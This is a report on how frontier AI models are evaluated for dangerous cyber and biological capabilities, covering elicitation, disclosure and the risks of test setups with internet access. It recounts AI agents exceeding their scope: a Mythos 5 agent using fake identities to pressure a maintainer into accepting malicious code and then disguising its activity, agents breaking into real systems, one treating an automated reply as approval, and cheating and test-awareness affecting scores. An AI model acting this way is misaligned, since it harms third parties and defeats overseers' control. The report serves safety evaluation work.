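A protein language model learns patterns from large numbers of protein sequences, much as a chatbot's model learns from text. Astra and Mythos 5.1 both did better than simple use of a protein language model, but that is notable only under Anthropic's standard. The companies also use different scoring measures, so the results don't show whether Astra or Mythos 5.1 is better.

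Anthropic's version is the clearest comparison with and without a biological tool in either card. In one condition, the model had only its own reasoning. In another, it also had a protein language model, and in the rest it had public data from which to train its own. With only its own reasoning, Mythos 5.1 got the best result of any model Anthropic tested. With the protein language model, it was about level with Mythos 5. When the training data included a different variety of the virus, it fell slightly behind Opus 5. Testing under only one condition would therefore have given a misleading ranking of the three models.

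In rating Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied less on these scores than on the findings of people who worked with the model. They found few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and overconfident plans, and this was the main reason the company concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic says better prompts and harnesses reduce some of these weaknesses, but the shortage of ideas remains "even with persistent effort".

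### From software to the laboratory

An agent can score well on a computer-based test with a design that would fail in reality. OpenAI has retired a DNA design test that scored designs against another program's predictions, because a model could do well by copying that program's errors. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can get past the checks on DNA orders, because it doubts that high-scoring designs would work biologically.

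*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), one of the few benchmarks that links the two settings, had agents write instructions for a laboratory robot. The agents had a command line, Python, web search and a simulator of the robot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview succeeded in all ten runs, while human experts, who had at most five hours and no AI help, averaged 0.20 out of 1. Some of the experts' mistakes were in programming, so the gap doesn't only reflect biological skill.

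The researchers also tried an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, on a real robot. An assistant told the model where everything was, sent it photographs, ran its scripts and passed back error messages. All three attempts joined harmless pieces of DNA correctly, a better success rate than in the simulated test. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents in the simulated test didn't always use the simulator to check their work, whereas the assistant kept returning errors until the script ran. A scaffold could return those errors automatically.

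These experiments show that a model can direct one short procedure when someone else sets up the equipment. Newer tests simulate longer procedures. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test by Sequitur Research in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out a simulated laboratory project on harmless stand-ins and plan how to check the results. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biological capability. SecureBio delivered its final report 14 weekdays after first getting access, compared with the 20 business days the Code gives as an example.

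### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether a model improves the laboratory work people do themselves, without a robot. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five harmless tasks that stood in for part of a virology project. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions and received objectives but no protocols.

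Both groups in the trial could use search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and YouTube, and had a four-hour introduction to using AI models. One group of 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The trial provided no specialised biology agent or laboratory automation.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). That difference is far too small to show whether the models helped or hindered them. The researchers had expected 40.4% of people with models and 18.8% of those without to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

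The researchers also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate stages. A modest benefit is therefore plausible, but the data are also compatible with no benefit.

The trial is an even weaker guide to the models of late 2026. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. Participants struggled most when they relied on the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend materials, which the models often got wrong. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology agents greatly reduce such errors. They warn against using their result to estimate worst-case risk or what people could do with extra scaffolds and tools.

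The participants' skill with AI may have affected the results too. Forty per cent of those with models never uploaded a picture for analysis, although the work included judging cells by eye. But participants who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, so more practice might not have helped much. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

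A trial like this can reveal obstacles that no question set or simulation contains. Its main weakness is that it is slow. The results appeared six months after the work ended, and developers had released stronger models by then.

### Do domain tools measure the model?

Testers disagree about how much specialised software to provide. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) argues that earlier tests either assess dangerous knowledge or limit tools to peripheral steps, so they don't measure how much biological software increases a model's abilities. A skilled attacker would presumably use the best software available, so testing a model without it means testing a setup that such a person would not choose.

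The objection to providing these tools is that the score may reflect the software's ability rather than the model's. If a design program produces good candidates almost regardless of its instructions, any model that can start the program will seem good at protein design. An expert who works with the model can also make it seem more capable than it is. Staff scientists at Anthropic who tried to get dangerous designs from Mythos 5.1 found that they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions. The company also noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often than other users.

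Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose comparing people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI, and varying the tools and scaffolds where possible. They measure uplift, the AI's contribution, by dividing people's performance with the AI by their performance without it. Anthropic did not make this comparison in an exercise on protecting crops from disease. Seven of the nine participants thought the task was impossible without the model, but Anthropic does not report that any team attempted it without the model.

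Suppose a free program helps people design enzymes for washing powder. Experts using it get a working enzyme 60% of the time, while novices, who can barely operate it, succeed 2% of the time. When an AI model runs the program for them, both groups succeed 65% of the time. Uplift is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, so it is about 1.1 for experts and more than 30 for novices, although the program, the model and the final success rate are the same.

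The objection is therefore strongest when a test concerns experts, who can already run the software. A high score then means little unless it beats what they achieve with the software alone. Novices may be unable to operate the software, so a model that does it for them removes a real obstacle. OpenAI's High level concerns novices, but the four question sets it uses for that level don't test whether a model can operate such software. OpenAI provides the biological models only in its tests for the Critical level, which concerns people who may not need help using them.

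## What do published reports show about elicitation in practice?

When a large developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card with results from its safety tests. Readers can sometimes tell from the card that the test setup was weak, but confirming that it was strong is much harder because that depends on what else the testers tried and when they stopped.

### Eight developers, then nine

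In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compared eight developers' reports with the elicitation rules in Appendix 3.2. Five of the eight entries read "Not Mentioned". The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) repeated the comparison in July with newer models and added Mistral.

| Developer | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
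| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: longer reasoning, repeated attempts, scaffolds, tools, prompts revised after failures, helpful-only model | Claude Opus 4.7: longer reasoning, repeated attempts, scaffolds, tools, helpful-only model |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: repeated attempts and tools; scaffolds, prompts and custom training "where relevant" | GPT-5.5: repeated attempts, scaffolds and tools for named tests; versions that refuse less |
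| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: scaffolds, tools, prompts, up to 50 attempts | Gemini 3.1 Pro: a longer-reasoning mode; other details come from the report on Gemini 3 Pro |
| Meta | Llama 4: not mentioned | Muse Spark: up to 30 attempts, scaffolds, tools, context management, helpful-only model |
| xAI | Grok 4: not mentioned | Grok 4.1: version without safeguards |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
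| Mistral | – | Not mentioned |

Within a year, Meta went from reporting nothing to having one of the most detailed entries. None of the July entries mentions rate limits, or any fine-tuning except to reduce refusals.

The comparison measures how clearly a company explains its methods, so a full entry can still describe weak elicitation. Google gets credit for using its longer-reasoning mode, but the model did significantly worse in Google's cyber tests with that mode on. Outsiders can question Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4.7 a "think" tool instead of extended thinking in its cyber tests only because Anthropic disclosed it.

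An empty entry is also ambiguous, because a provider may have explained its elicitation without publishing it. Mistral has signed the Code, which requires signatories to explain their elicitation to the AI Office but usually not to the public.

Both comparisons describe reporting at one point in time, and the system cards from September 2026 are more informative in places. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the tools and limits for its RNA test, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes scores at several levels of reasoning effort. But OpenAI still describes its search for better scaffolds and prompts with the words "where relevant", as it did for GPT-5.

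### What a usable disclosure contains

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to start with the claim they want to support. To claim that one model beats another, they should give both the same tasks, budget and harness, or the same fixed set of harnesses. To estimate what a model can do, they should use the strongest credible setup. Their report should state which of these claims the score supports.

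Fennick, the invented signatory, could describe its cyber test of F3 in eight lines:

| Item | Fennick's entry | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Release candidate, helpful-only | Whether Fennick tested the model it sells |
| Scaffold version | In-house multi-agent scaffold, version 4 | Whether later scores come from the same software |
| Tools | Command line, file editor, web search, network scanner, decompiler | Whether an attacker would have something the model lacked |
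| Limit per run | 25 million tokens or ten hours | Whether long tasks had room to finish |
| Attempts | 25 per target; one success is enough | Whether the score reflects reliability or persistence |
| Refusals | 2% of runs | How many failures may have nothing to do with ability |
| Tuning | Two engineers for three weeks; six scaffolds tried | Whether misuse actors could put in more work |
| Score against budget | 15 targets at 2.5 hours, 18 at five, 21 at ten | Whether the score was still rising |

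The last two lines show two problems that a report giving only the final score of 21 would hide. First, Fennick's engineers spent six person-weeks on tuning, while the four criminals in its scenario have two months each. Second, the score rises by three targets with each doubling of the time. On that trend, F3 would solve 24 targets in twenty hours, enough to reach Fennick's next risk tier.

OpenAI's playbook covers most of these items and adds the cost per success. It recommends labeling a score that is still rising as a lower bound. Its example is a UK AISI cyber test in which raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. However, its list of what reports should include has no separate item for how long the testers spent on tuning, which is the information a reader most needs to compare the testers' effort with an attacker's.

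Under the playbook, evaluators should also explain how they checked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and sandbagging. These checks can change what a score means. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead to unlearning or block its deployment, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence against sandbagging than they first appear.

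### Academic papers

Many published papers leave out basic settings that a provider or regulator might need when looking for a second opinion. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 academic evaluations of language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off, and 18.4% of full-text articles gave the date of the test.

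The median paper tested a model well behind the best available at the time. The gap was about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. It was only about a third as large in papers that stated their test date, so some of it may come from how the researchers estimated missing dates.

Gringras and Salahshoor use a simple calculation to show how losses from weak settings could compound. If each of nine parts of a setup retains 90% of a model's performance, and the effects are independent, the model retains 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of its performance. They acknowledge that real settings interact and can compensate for one another.

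The audit didn't rerun any experiments, so it can't show how many conclusions would change with a better setup, and it isn't a study of developers' safety reports. But it estimates that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general. The audit gives a good reason to check which model the researchers tested, and how, before citing a paper as evidence that "AI" lacks a dangerous skill.

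### When outsiders test the same model

Developers and outside evaluators often test the same model but seldom run the same tasks, so a gap between their results can have several causes. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 succeeded in 96% of its attempts at 35 hacking exercises, which left almost no room to measure improvement. UK AISI's test, a simulated attack on a company network, was hard enough to show a limit. According to the Future of Life Institute, the full attack would take a person more than ten hours, and the model completed about five hours' worth of that work.

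OpenAI's biology results for GPT-5.5 broadly agree with those of an outside tester, SecureBio. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026 with the biological content filter off. The model beat every human expert score on the question sets. It also did well on agentic tasks, but those results were less conclusive. OpenAI found that the model passed expert baselines on some knowledge tests but fell short of the company's thresholds on practical design tasks.

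Results differ more when the test setups differ more. OpenAI's own harness nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's cyber tests of GPT-6 Astra also gave more alarming results than Irregular's, although the two sets of tests used different targets.

In both cases the developer had the stronger setup. Critics of self-testing might expect the opposite, but developers want high scores on a puzzle benchmark, and they also know their models best.

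OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on elicitation and asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, which should prevent some very low scores. But evaluators who use only the developer's scaffold will miss any capabilities it fails to elicit, so they should also try one of their own. When UK AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5, its experts used Codex to build a custom harness that carried a jailbreak from one turn to the next, and the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied.

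### Three levels of access

The Code requires adequate access for outside evaluators but leaves much of the detail open. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including the one before. It matches them to three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods.

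| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Answers and written reasoning; helpful-only version; control over safety classifiers | Fine-tuning; sampling controls; probabilities of each token | The model's internal activations and gradients |
| Setup | System prompt; list of tools and scaffolds | Tool configurations; sampling settings | How the scaffold works |
| Developer's own tests | Short statements about results and elicitation | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
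| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Level 2 makes the biggest difference to elicitation because it adds fine-tuning, which can recover skills that prompting fails to elicit. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer this level today. Under their scheme, developers disclose how the scaffold works only at Level 3, which seems late for something that can change a score so much. An evaluator at Level 2 would have to rebuild the scaffold or use a different one.

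Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code is open to other readings and that their picture of current practice comes from public information. Some of that information is about very brief arrangements. For example, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but the assurance did not cover how OpenAI had obtained those results.

Time is often the tightest constraint. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before a release was between two and three weeks, which is less than 20 business days (four weeks). NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra, narrowed its assessment to fit, and got only four days. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three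 weeks or less usually can't build custom scaffolds or rerun failed tests. A low score from such a test is weak evidence of what a patient attacker could do.

Longer tests can delay a release, and the model may change while evaluators are still testing it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the cost of computation are also putting pressure on evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms because they have all the bargaining power. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

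### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testing the final version of a model comes too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so Apollo wants "embedded" evaluators who have the same access as employees. Its argument is mainly about models that misbehave, but embedded evaluators could also help with elicitation. They could watch the tuning, read the failed runs and see which scaffolds the team discarded. An outside evaluator with a week's access to the finished model can't do any of this.

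Apollo evaluates models itself, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. Embedding evaluators also makes it harder for them to stay independent. According to NPR, Anthropic announced the first such partnership in mid-September with the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computation still gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

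### Why developers withhold details

Some details are dangerous to publish. A full transcript from a biology test might name a pathogen or explain a technique, and a published attack scaffold would save criminals the work of building their own. Others are commercially valuable. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use token probabilities to infer a model's size and architecture, and that competitors could copy data and training methods. Preparing material for outsiders also takes staff time.

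Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a developer that sees the questions could train on them, even by accident (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*).

These reasons don't cover most of Fennick's eight lines. Publishing a token limit, a number of attempts or a refusal rate helps an attacker very little, and a developer can name the type of scaffold without publishing its code. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) recommends a similar compromise for test questions, which is to print one example with hazardous details removed, such as the name of the virus.

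In the EU, developers give the AI Office the details that should stay private in a confidential Model Report. The report describes the elicitation and includes sample outputs, without exposing either to competitors or criminals. The Office receives reports from several companies, so unlike any single developer, it can notice when one company gives its model far fewer attempts or weaker tools than the others do.

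But because the reports are confidential, the Office has to judge elicitation itself, and the task is no easier for its officials. They need enough expertise to recognise a poor scaffold from a description and a handful of samples, and outside researchers who might spot the problem never see the report. The Office could partly address this by using its power to request access to a model and rerunning a few of the tests with a different scaffold.

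An independent reviewer could also inspect the private material and publish only a conclusion, as Apollo Research suggests. In July, the Future of Life Institute found no such review of dangerous capability tests at any of the nine companies. An Illinois bill, SB 315, would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, give the auditor unredacted documents, and publish a redacted version of the audit report. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework, so the audit would reveal little about elicitation if the framework barely mentions it.

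## What are the dangers of realistic test setups?

A test that closely resembles a real attack may need live internet access. An attacker's agent can look up a newly published flaw, download a scanner, or open an account on any site that accepts new users. If testers give their agent the same access, it can also reach people and computers outside the test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared one such incident to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

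Capability testing adds to the danger because testers switch off safeguards that would hide what the model can do, which leaves the agent less restricted than the version customers use. Testers also set tasks hard enough to find the model's limits, so the agent may be unable to finish its task in the intended way.

### The AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026

In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with an existing one. It ran seven models 122 times in total, giving each agent a cyber security challenge to solve. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. AISI also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The institute calls both choices common practice, although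 it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving a test system. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, and they stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, all since 25 July.

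| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It researched the open-source project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity so that it looked harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people and tried to plant instructions for other AI coding tools to follow.

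The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on human vigilance. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, and none needed to, because the testers had provided the connection.

AISI identifies several causes. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the intended scope, but some agents with correct instructions also went out of scope. Nobody was monitoring the runs live or had told the agents what they must not do online. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

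AISI could not tell how far the agent believed it was acting in a fictional scenario. Anthropic's review, published on 23 October, found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". It remained difficult even after the company told the model it was dealing with real developers, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Clearer instructions alone might therefore not have prevented the incident.

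The open connection also affected the measurement. One agent left public messages, accounts and files for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The usual pass@k calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and these later runs no longer were.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that it had made them and could resume most evaluation activity:

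- Tighter network controls. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, where they previously granted it by default in tests like this one.
- Live monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run.
- A review of test design. Designers should assume that a capable model may exceed its task, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the intended solution works.

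### Other incidents in 2026

Most of the other incidents during tests began with a connection that nobody had meant to provide.

| Developer and tester | What happened | How the agent got internet access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own tests | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and saw some private information | Escape from a sandbox |
| OpenAI, tested by Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a weakness in a real website | Misconfiguration |
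| Anthropic, tests built by an outside partner | Four incidents, including break-ins at three organisations | Misconfiguration |
| Meta, tested by an outside company | A model in development hacked another party's system | Misconfiguration |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, tested by UK AISI | 19 unsanctioned actions | Intended access |

*From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) describes the Hugging Face case. OpenAI distinguishes the misconfiguration at Irregular from AISI's intended access. An article on the website of US Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes Meta's incident. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* mentions reports of misbehaviour by Google's AI, but does not specify whether it happened during a test.

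A misconfiguration can make a test's instructions misleading. Anthropic reports that Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, which gave it a reason to treat real systems as practice targets. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol mistook a real website for a practice target, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026).

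Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run in twelve. These rates aren't comparable because most of Anthropic's runs presumably had no connection and AISI's count comes from one difficult challenge.

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes another incident in October, when agents in an outside company's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, though they accessed no private data.

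### Which tests have resumed?

By December 2026, much of the paused testing had resumed under tighter rules. AISI published new results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The word "most" in AISI's October announcement implies that some evaluations were still on hold then.

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and internal ones briefly. It announced on 31 August that the external tests had resumed, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. The company later disabled live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

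OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after a misconfiguration gave a model limited internet access during a training run. It restarted training on 1 October without live internet access, which it considers unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that outside testing of OpenAI's newest models has also resumed.

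### What can replace the live internet?

Removing internet access completely is difficult. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI kept some connections for logging, authentication and performance data. Its test agents then found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since installed patches and tightened network restrictions. Adler has said that physically disconnecting the data centres would require research teams at sites around the world, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

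Evaluators therefore combine several partial substitutes, each of which changes what the test measures.

| Substitute | What the agent can still do | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network | Attack machines and build on earlier steps | Real users, human defenders, most outside services |
| Recorded web pages | Search and read stored material | New pages, pages nobody stored, anything that needs an account or a reply |
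| Approved site list | Use the live sites that testers selected | Tools and information the testers didn't foresee |
| Human approval | Take a risky step once a person agrees | Speed, and some independence if the answers contain hints |
| Live monitoring | Use most of the connection | Runs that the monitor stops by mistake |

A simulated network can make an attack easier or harder than it would be in reality. AISI's Zero Energy range had no human defenders and ran with one Windows protection turned off for technical reasons, as Help Net Security notes, and both of these help the attacker. But the range also had no real users to deceive and none of the outdated systems that accumulate in real companies, so it lacked some routes that criminals would try.

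Simulations also let testers study behaviour that would be unacceptable on the live internet. After its incident, AISI built a simulated internet and watched for out-of-scope attacks on open-source software. GPT-5.5 never completed one, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These rates reflect what the models tend to do as well as what they can do. The main limitation is that the models may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently. AISI reported in April that, in an earlier experiment, an agent inside one of its sandboxes identified the institute by name.

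A list of approved sites gives limited protection, because an agent can use the same site for both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, many security tools are on GitHub, which is also where the Mythos 5 agent approached the maintainer. Testers could let the agent download files from GitHub but block it from posting there, or give it a stored copy of the tools.

Human approval works only if a person makes the decision. In the simulated internet test, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Having people answer would take a lot of time. If an agent made 300 requests per run and each took a minute to check, reviewing 122 runs would take 610 hours.

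Live monitoring interferes least with a realistic test. Anthropic's new classifier checks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI aims to raise alerts within 30 minutes, and its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing infrastructure as is allocated to the work it monitors, according to SiliconANGLE. An alert after 30 minutes can limit an attack that lasts for days, but it comes too late to stop a message that the agent has already sent to a stranger.

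Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* (2026) describes the writer Ava Callegari's proposal to use such controls in stages. Testers would begin with simulated networks and artificial targets, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. They would allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of destinations and human approval.

### Does containment now hide capabilities?

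Containment probably lowers some scores, but the available figures don't show how much it lowers them in cyber tests. OpenAI published no ExploitGym score with internet access, and GPT-6 Astra's 2.4-point gain from web search on biology questions is weak evidence of how much access would help with hacking.

How much a test loses by isolating the agent should depend on the task. An agent that looks for flaws in a local copy of a program may need little from the internet if the testers have installed the right software. But an agent that has to trick an employee into revealing a password needs someone to answer its messages, so the testers would have to play the employee themselves or have another model do it.

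Stronger models may also cope better with missing downloads. On Zero Energy, both Astra models succeeded partly by building or repairing their own tools. Simulated tests can therefore still reveal very strong capabilities. Missing downloads would probably hurt a weaker model's performance more if it can't write the tool it needs.

Testers don't always need full realism. If a model crosses a capability threshold on a closed network, a live test is unnecessary. The lack of internet access matters most when the model falls just short of the threshold. Testers could then add stored web pages and tools and repeat the test, or treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold. Both options are safer than giving the model internet access, though a provider that wants to release the model may dislike the second.

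Under the EU Code, evaluation results should be informative about a model's behaviour outside the test environment, so a signatory that restricts access should explain how the restriction may have affected the score. The signatory could report the type of connection, the tools and sites it withheld, and the number of runs that the controls interrupted.

Suppose an agent makes 40 attempts at a cyber exercise. It succeeds in 18 and fails in 16, and the monitor stops the other six. Counting the stopped runs as failures gives a success rate of 45%, but the rate would have been 60% if all six had succeeded. The testers read the transcripts and find that four of the stopped agents were trying to download an ordinary decompiler from a site that wasn't on the approved list. The other two were trying to contact a real person.

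The testers install the decompiler and repeat all 40 attempts. This time 22 succeed, and the monitor stops two because the model tried to contact someone outside the test. The report should give the result as 55%, or up to 60% if the stopped attempts would have succeeded, and describe it as a lower bound on what the model could do with open access. It should also describe how the model tried to contact outsiders, which doesn't count as success but matters to anyone who plans to give the model an internet connection.

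## How strong a downstream builder must the tests match?

Even if testers keep an agent off the live internet, somebody may later connect the same model to it. Outsiders can also add better scaffolds, larger budgets and specialised tools. A provider can't try every combination, so it has to decide whose efforts its tests should match.

### Four possible standards

The invented signatory Fennick and its model F3 show how far apart the answers can be.

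| Standard | What Fennick would have to match | Where the standard appears |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own products | Its coding agent | The Code's use-context minimum, for planned integrations |
| Integrations already known | The security firm's multi-agent product as well | The same minimum, for integrations of similar models |
| The resources of a defined misuse actor | Anything four criminals could do with €5,000 and two months | The Code's misuse-actor minimum; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework; Anthropic's weapons thresholds, by implication |
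| The strongest system anyone could plausibly build | The best attack agent that any company, agency or group of volunteers could build on F3 | No framework in full, though some wording points towards it |

A provider that tests only its own products knows exactly what they contain, and the results reflect the way many customers will use the model. This is also the cheapest option. None of the main frameworks limits testing to the provider's own products, because customers who buy API access choose their own tools. Testing only those products makes sense if nobody can reach the model any other way.

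If known integrations are the standard, a provider can look at existing products and see what other teams have achieved. It seems unfair to blame a provider for missing a product that nobody had built. But criminals don't announce their tools, and commercial builders often keep the best parts of theirs secret. A new model may also make products possible that nobody could build on older ones.

Describing a specific misuse actor ties the test to the harm it is meant to prevent, gives testers a budget to plan for, and gives critics something specific to dispute. Anthropic once tested on this basis. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists "elicitation under attacker scenarios" as part of the company's full evaluations at the time. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version of the company's policy, quotes a description of an attacker with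 funding and up to a year, but no initial expertise. The approach fails if the description is wrong or ignores tools the actor could get from others. For example, Fennick's four criminals might be able to subscribe to the security firm's product even though they couldn't develop it for €5,000.

The best argument for matching the strongest plausible system is that only one builder has to succeed. If that builder publishes the scaffold, everyone else can use it too. METR's comparison of companies' policies describes full elicitation as intended to avoid underestimating "the full capabilities of the model", which taken literally would require matching the strongest system. METR's own stopping rule requires less, and OpenAI's promise to use the best available scaffolds probably covers only existing tools. In practice, the search for the strongest system never ends, because a team can't know that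 it has found it.

The four standards don't always run from weakest to strongest. A lone amateur may have far fewer resources than the makers of a commercial product, so a test built around the amateur could be less demanding. The Code therefore requires both minimums.

### What the Code leaves open

Three phrases in Appendix 3.2 decide how demanding the two minimums are.

| Phrase | What the Code provides | What remains open to interpretation |
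|---|---|---|
| Misuse actors "relevant to the systemic risk scenario" | The signatory writes "appropriate" scenarios; the glossary has no entry for "misuse actor" | Whether the tests must match the strongest relevant actor; whether borrowed tools count |
| Integrations "known to the Signatory" | An integration of a similar model counts only if the signatory knows of it | Whether a signatory may ignore what it could easily have found out |
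| "Cannot exclude a similar use" | No standard of proof and no definition of "similar use" | Whether a ban in the terms of service is enough |

The Code's glossary defines an "appropriate" scenario as one that is suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues also list the potential number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the sources of risk. A signatory that describes a weak attacker to reduce the cost of its tests would therefore struggle to defend the scenario. The Code refers to "misuse actors" in the plural, and a team can't match all of them without matching the strongest, though the Code doesn't explicitly require tests to do so.

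State agencies are a harder case, because a provider might argue that they are irrelevant if they could carry out the attack without the model. An agency still seems relevant if the model would make its attack much more damaging, since the Code also covers models that do this.

A company can choose the actors by working through the scenario in detail. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), Anthropic mapped the actors, attack pathways and harms in plausible catastrophes. Companies also revise their choices. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees, from the attackers that one of its security standards had to stop. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision, and a company post on the EU Code attributes it to a deeper understanding of the threats and of its models. The change concerned theft of the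 model rather than elicitation, but a similar change to the misuse actor would make a capability test easier to pass even if its tasks stayed the same.

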